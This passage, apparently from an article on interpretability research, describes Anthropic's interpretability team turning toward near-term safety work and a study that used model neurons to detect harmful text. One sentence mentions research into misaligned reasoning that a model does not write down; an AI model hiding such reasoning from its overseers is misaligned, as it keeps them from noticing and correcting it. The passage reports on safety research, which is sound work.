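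By the end of 2026 much of the field's best-known group, Anthropic's interpretability team, had also come to prioritise practical use. Lindsey says the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour and looks for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. It also continues some basic research, at different levels of abstraction. In October Anthropic described an improved tool that reads off the concepts represented in a model's middle layers without tracing a circuit.

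Cataloguers can use this shift without giving up the catalogue. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their automatic descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A test like this gives cataloguers a reason to check some entries before others. These priorities reflect today's models and worries, so cataloguers should save enough of the remaining entries for someone with a different problem to rerun them.
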